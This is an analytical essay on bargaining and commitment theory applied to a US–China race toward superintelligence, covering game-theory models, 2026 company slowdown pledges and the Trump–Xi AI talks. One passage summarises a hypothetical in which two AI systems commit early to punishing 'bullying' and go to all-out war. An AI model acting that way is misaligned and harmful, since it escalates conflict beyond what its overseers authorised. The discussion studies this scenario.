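For any value of *q*, there is an equilibrium in which the players fail to agree with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium has some risk of failure. The players know the odds and calculate correctly, but each hopes that he will be stuck with his demand while the other can give in.

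Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008, using a model in which each attempt to commit has the same chance of success, however greedy the demand. Both players therefore demand the entire pie and always risk getting nothing. They keep trying to commit even when attempts are very reliable, whereas in the payoff table trying stops being the obvious choice at a success rate of one in three. The results differ because a player who accepts none of the pie is as badly off as one who reaches no agreement, while a driver who swerves survives. If yielding in the table were worth 0 instead of 2, both sides would try at any success rate short of certainty. A government is in this position if it thinks second place in AI would be as bad as a catastrophe.

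*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models talks in which each party can declare that it will reject any share below some level, but the declaration binds only some of the time. When every party has to agree, an efficient outcome is possible only if there are few enough parties and their declarations are likely enough to bind. This suggests that a halt requiring the consent of several AI powers could be harder to negotiate than one between two.

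Dutta adds the case in which the costs of backing down become public before anyone has to give in. His example is the activist Anna Hazare, who demanded an anti-corruption law that the Indian government opposed. Nobody could tell beforehand whom the public would support. Hazare attracted so many followers that he couldn't retreat without losing credibility with them. The government had less to lose, and it gave way.

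If both players can observe these costs almost exactly, and the costs can take any value in a range that includes small ones, disagreement becomes much rarer. A player who demands more leaves less for his opponent to accept, so the opponent is more likely to insist on his own terms. When both players face the same cost, they always agree. But if the cost can only be zero or prohibitive, they may still fail to agree.

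This is only partly reassuring for AI. Beijing can learn something from polls and elections about what an American president would lose by holding back, but Washington has no comparable way to measure what China's leaders would lose by retreating. Dutta's reasoning also implies that a rival is more likely to genuinely refuse a demand to abandon frontier AI altogether than a demand for a limited pause.

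People sometimes do better than these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One proposed a split and the other set a minimum acceptable share. If the offer was below that minimum, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share. In theory, the proposer gains nothing by committing, so the responder should insist on 10 euros. In practice, both tended to commit to about half, and in later rounds they lost almost no money to failed agreements. Pairs who couldn't commit lost significantly more.

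An even split of 12 euros is easy to recognize, and the experimenters enforced every deal. Mutual restraint might be the equivalent of an even split in an AI race, but each government would have to check that the other was keeping to it. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders didn't change their commitments when they learned what the proposer had committed to. If officials behaved like those responders, learning of a rival's red line wouldn't make them more cautious.

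### Waiting for a commitment to lapse

Commitments don't always last. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) assume that each commitment wears off at a random time. The negotiators begin with incompatible offers and wait until one commitment lapses, then make a deal. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the terms.

A strike costs both sides money while they hold out, but an AI race could end in disaster before either side's commitment lapsed. Suppose two committed governments face a 10% chance of catastrophe each year while both race, and each commitment has an independent 20% chance of lapsing at the end of the year. If the danger ends as soon as one commitment lapses, the chance of catastrophe is about 24%. Raising each commitment's chance of lapsing to 50% lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 13%.

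### Committing before thinking

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, coined the term "commitment race" for the pressure to commit before the other side does. He was writing about AI systems that choose only by expected consequences. Such a system gives in to any threat it believes, so another system can exploit it by committing first. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible, when it has done the least thinking.

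Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early in their development, to punish anyone who bullies them, meaning only to protect themselves. Their ideas of a fair division differ slightly because each uses a different formula from bargaining theory. When they meet, each regards what the other considers a fair demand as bullying, and they go to all-out war.

He measures how early a commitment is by what the system knows when it commits, not by the clock. A system that already knows of a rival's commitment has a reason to give way, so it may prefer not to find out. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post, proposed that a superintelligence deliberately avoid modeling its opponent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, though he thought the proposal might still keep a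 small clash between commitments from escalating.

Another proposed defense is to resist unfair demands some of the time. In the payoff table, B could resolve to race slightly more than one time in four against a committed A. A's average payoff would then fall below 3, so A would gain nothing by committing. If the crash is worth −20 to A, a chance just above 4.2% is enough. But once A has committed, B would rather yield for certain, so B's resolution works only if B is committed to it.

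Governments can't rewrite their own minds, but they may face a similar temptation to commit before they know how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose A thinks racing alone is equally likely to be worth 4 or 1. If A commits now and B yields, A gets an average of 2.5. If A investigates first and B stays uncommitted, A can race in the safe case and show restraint in the dangerous one, for an average of 3.5. If B commits while A is investigating, A yields and gets 2. So A should commit without investigating if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that B would commit in the meantime. If both think so, they may both commit and crash over a prize worth only 1.

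### Tan's suicide region

In the payoff table, a worse catastrophe makes both sides more careful, but Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference in a race to deploy AGI. In the May 2026 version of his model, the side that deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and that side wins a prize *V*. Otherwise, both sides lose *D*. The side that comes second pays nothing and, in the simplest case, wins nothing.

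Deploying first is therefore worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and coming second is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out. A side deploys whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, no matter how bad a catastrophe would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 5, deploying reduces a side's payoff by 1, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe reduces each side's payoff by 20. The expected payoff is −1 for deploying first and −4 for coming second. So each side hurries to deploy, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built the system.

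Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 1.25 to 6.25. If a catastrophe costs 100, the upper end rises to 26.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which countries race at an expected loss. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. There the cost of war doesn't cancel out, so it discourages a first strike.

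The result depends on Tan's explicit assumption that waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe. A side that waits faces the same 20% risk because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. The comparison leaves out the possibility that both wait, which in the example would be worth 0 to each, better than −1. Tan answers that he is describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Each side in his model therefore treats the other as if it had irrevocably committed to accelerating.

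The assumption fits awkwardly with Tan's own account of safety research, in which the chance of failure falls steadily as more time is spent on it. By his formula, doubling that time would reduce a 20% risk to 4%. Suppose B no longer feels hurried when A drops out and takes twice as long. Holding back is then worth −0.8 to A, compared with −1 for deploying first, so A holds back. If a catastrophe is worth −100, holding back is worth −4 and deploying first −17, so a larger catastrophe now deters A much more strongly.

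How bad a catastrophe must be to make A hold back depends on how much risk A's own racing adds. In the example, A gains 3 from deploying first if the risk is the same either way. If its racing adds 16 percentage points of risk, A holds back when the loss from a catastrophe is more than about 19. If it adds only three points, roughly the difference that the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply for a second racer, the loss has to be more than 100, or 20 times the prize. Tan's conclusion is therefore a fair approximation when a second racer adds little risk, but a poor one when most of the risk comes from haste.

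In an extension of the model, Tan shows that a larger catastrophe can also push a side toward racing. If A thinks its own AGI would have an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's only 60%, coming second is worth −8 to A. A would then rather deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, and a worse catastrophe would make it more eager. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as company leaders who have justified racing by claiming to be safer than their rivals. If two governments each believed they were the safer one, warnings about catastrophe would speed up the race.

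Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster wouldn't slow the race much, because it would only raise each side's estimate of *D*. But governments might also conclude from a disaster that safe AGI is less likely than they had thought. That would matter even in his model, where a side wins the prize only if the AGI is safe. In the example, a side that lowered its estimate from 80% to 15% would stop, because its expected prize of 0.75 would be less than the cost of 1. Governments could also learn that haste caused the disaster, which would undermine the assumption that waiting is useless.

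Tan suggests removing the incentive to deploy too early by making the first side post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without safety certification, or by guaranteeing the second side part of the prize. In the example, that share would have to be about 44%, which is a lot to ask of a government that expects to win.

### Commitments or habits

An article based on Tan's argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places the United States and China in the suicide region today, claiming that both know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. The public record doesn't fit this claim well. Trump has dismissed the danger as a hoax, and China's leaders do talk about losing control of AI but don't seem to be aiming mainly at AGI. Both governments may be pressing on because they want the benefits of AI and doubt that it will bring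 disaster soon, in which case neither is knowingly risking its own destruction.

Neither government has clearly given up the option to hold back, so their current positions look more like habits than commitments. No American law requires the United States to race, and most of its data centers would still be useful after a halt. Chinese officials insist that development must continue, but they have announced no penalty for themselves if it doesn't. China's investment in domestic chips makes it easier to race, but those chips would also be useful if it stopped pursuing superintelligence.

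This judgment is uncertain because neither government has faced a serious test. Washington has given up several chip controls under pressure, but Beijing hasn't offered to stop frontier development if the United States does, so no American president has had to accept or refuse such an offer. China's leaders could also have made private promises to each other that would be damaging to break.

A rival can mistake a habit for a commitment. In chicken this would help the side with the habit, since the rival would yield. In a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma, a government that thinks its rival can't stop has a reason to race, and its racing then leads the rival to think the same about it. In a trust game both might go on racing even though each would rather stop if the other did. American arguments that China will press ahead whatever the United States does encourage this cycle whether or not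 they are true.

Repeated bargaining leaves more room for a deal. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies players whose commitments expire after every round of talks, as when a government gives its delegates new instructions each time. The players agree immediately. The player making the offer gains nothing by committing, so he gives the other side the share it insists on, provided that this leaves him no worse off than waiting. The truce over chips and rare earths works a little like this, since its suspensions are renewable. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* likewise finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. Washington and Beijing have years of practice bargaining over trade, but almost none over superintelligence.

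Some of the habits may become harder to change. If companies keep borrowing at the 2026 rate, a future president would face more lenders and shareholders who could lose money from a halt.

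## Conditional pledges and ways of backing down

A government can also commit itself to restraint. In the payoff table, mutual restraint gives each side 3, but either can get 4 by racing alone. Suppose A and B each promise to hold back, and each would face a penalty of 1.5 for racing while the other kept its word. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, so neither gains by breaking its promise. Any penalty above 1 has the same effect.

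The penalty also deters cheating only if the other side is likely enough to detect it. If A expects to be caught only half the time, a penalty of 1.5 averages out to 0.75, which is less than the gain of 1 from cheating. To deter A, the chance of detection would have to be above two in three, or above one in five if the penalty were 5.

### Promises that depend on the other side

The penalty in this example applies only if the rival holds back. A government that bound itself to restraint whatever its rival did would get 2 while the rival raced and got 4. A conditional pledge is supposed to prevent this by combining a promise of restraint with a threat to start racing again if the rival cheats. But in chicken, A would rather yield than crash, so B may doubt that A would carry out the threat.

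Suppose B moves first and A sees the move. A has threatened to race if B races, and B thinks there is a chance *s* that A means it. Racing gives B an average payoff of 4 − 4*s*. If A has made only the threat, B expects A to race alone once B holds back, which leaves B with 2, so B holds back only if *s* is above one-half. If A has also promised restraint in return, B gets 3 by holding back, and *s* only has to be above one-quarter. A would do better with the threat alone if B fully believed it, but a government whose threats are doubted gains by adding the promise.

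Often the only penalty for breaking a conditional pledge is that the other side stops keeping its own. Suppose the two sides receive the payoffs in the table every year, and that after a breach they fall back on the mixed-strategy equilibrium, which is worth 2.67 a year to each. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 0.33 in every later year. Keeping the pledge is better only if the contest has at least a 75% chance each year of continuing for another. If the breach takes two years to discover, the required chance rises to about 87%. This condition is harder to meet in an AI contest, because the first state to build superintelligence might end the contest and then have no use for its rival's restraint.

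If the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, penalties for cheating aren't enough to ensure restraint. Suppose mutual racing is worth 2.5, so that each side would rather race than yield to a racer. The same penalty of 1.5 then turns the contest into a trust game, in which each side holds back only if it expects the other to.

### Schelling on promises

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling treated a promise as a commitment to the other party, which a bargain requires whenever it leaves someone a reason to cheat. Being able to make one is an advantage. He noted that corporations can borrow money because they have the legal right to be sued, since nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be held to its word. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears being identified. The victim would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling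 suggested that the victim could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could blackmail him if he talked.

No court can hold governments to their promises, so they need some other means of enforcement. Schelling thought that two countries wishing to keep an island out of military use might have to destroy its usefulness. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement on chips or data centers, which inspectors can count, whereas a promise not to let AI systems design their successors would leave the necessary equipment in place.

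He also suggested dividing a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity provided the other does, whoever pays first takes a big risk. If they pay in many small installments, neither risks more than one at a time, and both can see what they would lose by destroying the trust they have built. A five-year halt to frontier training could likewise become ten half-year halts. Dividing the halt helps much less if six months of secret work could decide the race.

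### Letting the other side retreat

A government that has vowed to race needs a way to stop. Schelling observed that a concession can show that an earlier commitment was a fraud and make the opponent doubt the next one. The side that concedes therefore needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of its original commitment that the opponent also finds persuasive.

An opponent has good reason to supply an excuse for backing down. Suppose A and B have both bound themselves to race, and A faces a penalty of 2.5 for backing down. Both race and get 0. If B can find a way to reduce A's penalty to 1, A does better to yield, because it gets 1 instead of 0, and B gets 4. Schelling advised separating an adversary's prestige from the dispute. He reasoned that if we would lose too much by backing down, we must hope that the adversary can back down, and help him if necessary.

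To end the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left, so Khrushchev could claim that the missiles had served their purpose of protecting the island. Kennedy also privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and insisted on secrecy because a public exchange would have looked like a retreat.

However, a leader who can easily excuse abandoning a vow to race can probably also excuse breaking a promise to stop. Vague wording that spares both sides embarrassment also makes a breach harder to identify.

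### The companies' offers to slow down

The first slowdown proposals of 2026 came from the AI industry. A July letter was called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

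Altman's reply resembles one of Schelling's small installments, since each company gave up a little and could see whether the other followed. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they make a later promise to slow down easier to check, provided they can report what they find. The pace of development still depended on agreement with other companies and eventually other countries. A company that broke its word on evaluators would mainly risk its reputation with employees, customers and regulators. That might be a serious loss for Anthropic, which has built its name on safety, but a company's reputational risk doesn't bind the United States. President Trump was meanwhile dismissing the warnings behind these proposals.

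Amodei's wish for democracies to keep a large lead makes sense for a company that fears Chinese competition, but it is a poor offer to China. A conditional pledge would promise to hold back for as long as China did. Under Amodei's reasoning, the slowdown instead depends on the lead, so Chinese companies could end it by catching up but would gain nothing by holding back. His third step, global cooperation, would need different terms.

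The terms of an agreement matter because freezing the current ranking makes it easier for the leader to keep and harder for its rival. Suppose that in the payoff table, mutual restraint preserving an American lead is worth 3.5 to the United States and 2.25 to China. The penalty for breaking the agreement must then exceed 0.5 for the United States to keep its promise and 1.75 for China to do so.

China's foreign ministry objected to the essay, and the idea that a slowdown would serve American dominance fits Zheng Youde's suspicion of the companies' safety warnings. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, and expected more controls to follow. They were writing about government talks, before Amodei's essay appeared, but people who saw a request for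 talks as a sign of weakness would probably see a request to slow down as a trick or a plea.

### The Trump–Xi talks

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi came to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two countries would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. But the White House didn't define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue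 amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

China's account of the same summit had a different emphasis. Xi said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Neither account contains a promise to slow down.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Asked on September 28 whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries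 to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already ruled this out, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

Three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. She said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. This objection also applies to Amodei's coalition of democracies.

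After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump made the statement that sounds most like a mutual pledge. He told reporters in Washington the next day that the technology "may be too super", and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), which carries NPR's report, notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same briefing he promised to keep pushing for data center construction.

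The Chinese account doesn't mention guardrails. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump may have meant only this by "guardrails", or he may have been describing something the leaders discussed and Beijing chose not to publish. The White House hadn't released its own account when CNA reported on the summit, so there was no American text to compare with the Chinese one.

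The other result, the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made using AI, is slightly more substantive. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described it as a ban on launching any "major military operation" without a person involved, and said it had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to agree on which operations count as major.

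| Pledge | What was promised | On what condition | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Outside evaluators inside the company | None | Reputation |
| OpenAI, September | The same | Offered as a match for Anthropic's | Reputation |
| Governments, September | Talks and an incident channel | None stated | Embarrassment, if anyone could show that an incident should have been reported |
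| Governments, November | Humans involved in major military decisions | Both sides comply | Small, because breaches are hard to see |
| Trump, November | "Joint guardrails", undefined | Xi takes part | None yet, because there is nothing specific to break |

None of these comes near the penalty of 1 that the payoff table requires, and most don't promise the kind of restraint the table covers. The trade truce is a better example of a conditional pledge. Each government has suspended specific measures, exporters notice quickly if the measures return, and either government can retaliate by letting its own suspension lapse.

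The AI understandings are also unusually personal. Trump assured Xi that relations would stay free of trouble while both men were in power, but Trump has only two years left in office. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver what he promised.

The talks look better as ways of backing down. In September Trump called the danger a hoax, so in November he could hardly justify limits by saying his critics had been right. "Joint guardrails" lets him present a change of course as a deal between two strong leaders, and "too super" lets him praise the technology while he does it. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese officials kept calling it AI in their English-language statements. This also helps, because each government can describe the talks to its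 own public in its own terms. There is no sign that either side designed the wording for this purpose, and Trump may just like his phrase.

### Mazarr's alternative

Michael Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects is part of a larger plan he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States would make the promise its official doctrine. The two countries could also work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Washington would limit its use of its new AI capabilities so that others didn't expect it to subjugate them.

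Mazarr adds three supports. The first is better intelligence about AI programs, including signs that someone is losing control of a system or misusing it. The second is enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The third, which he considers the most important, is resilience: protected infrastructure, stronger cybersecurity, trained populations and the ability to keep functioning during a disaster.

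He concedes that promises alone won't be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He proposes making the promise easier to keep by making an attack less attractive. In the earlier sabotage example, B could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by stopping A's project, and should try if the chance of war was below one in three, assuming the sabotage would work. If A's defenses cut the chance of success to one in five, B should attack only if the chance of war is below one in 11. (For a chance of success *s*, the limit is *s*/(2 + *s*).) American self-restraint also makes an attack less attractive. If B expects second place to be worth 2.5 instead of 2, then even sabotage that is certain to work is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below one in six.

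A promise not to attack is also easier to check than a promise not to race. Everyone would notice a missile hitting a data center, although a cyberattack might be mistaken for an accident.

But Mazarr's pledge leaves both countries free to race. He wants the United States to keep investing, China would presumably do the same, and each might mistake the other's precautionary investment for an attempt to win. If most of the danger comes from haste, the plan lowers the risk of war but does little to prevent loss of control, beyond the alignment and control work he includes under resilience. He can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with time to notice problems and adapt. Someone who expects a rapid intelligence recursion would want both countries to stop racing.

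Parts of his plan also conflict. Each side is supposed to learn as much as it can about the other's AI program while hiding and dispersing its own. If both hide successfully, neither learns much, and a slowdown would be harder to verify if they later wanted one.

### Pledges without checks

In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, a pledge without checks does not bind either side, because racing against a restrained rival brings a better outcome than keeping the promise. If there is no chance of detection, even an enormous penalty will not deter cheating.

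The objection is weaker in a trust game, where each side wants to hold back if the other does. A promise could then work without any penalty, by changing what the other side expects. But a government that meant to race might make the same promise, since it too would prefer its rival to hold back. Beijing would learn more from a step that Washington would be foolish to take if it planned to race, such as letting foreign inspectors count the chips in the largest American data centers. Kratsios's hostility to international control makes such a step unlikely for now.

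Congress could bind the United States without an agreement. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on it to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. A statute would be much harder to abandon than a remark at a press briefing, and China could read it. But a law that applied whatever China did would be an unconditional pledge, which in chicken gives the rival a payoff of 4. Such a law would be less risky if Chan is right that China isn't aiming at AGI, or if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models.

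Congress could instead let the ban lapse if China kept racing, but someone would have to judge whether it had. If the law left that judgment to the president, he could end the pause whenever he wanted, and Beijing would know it.
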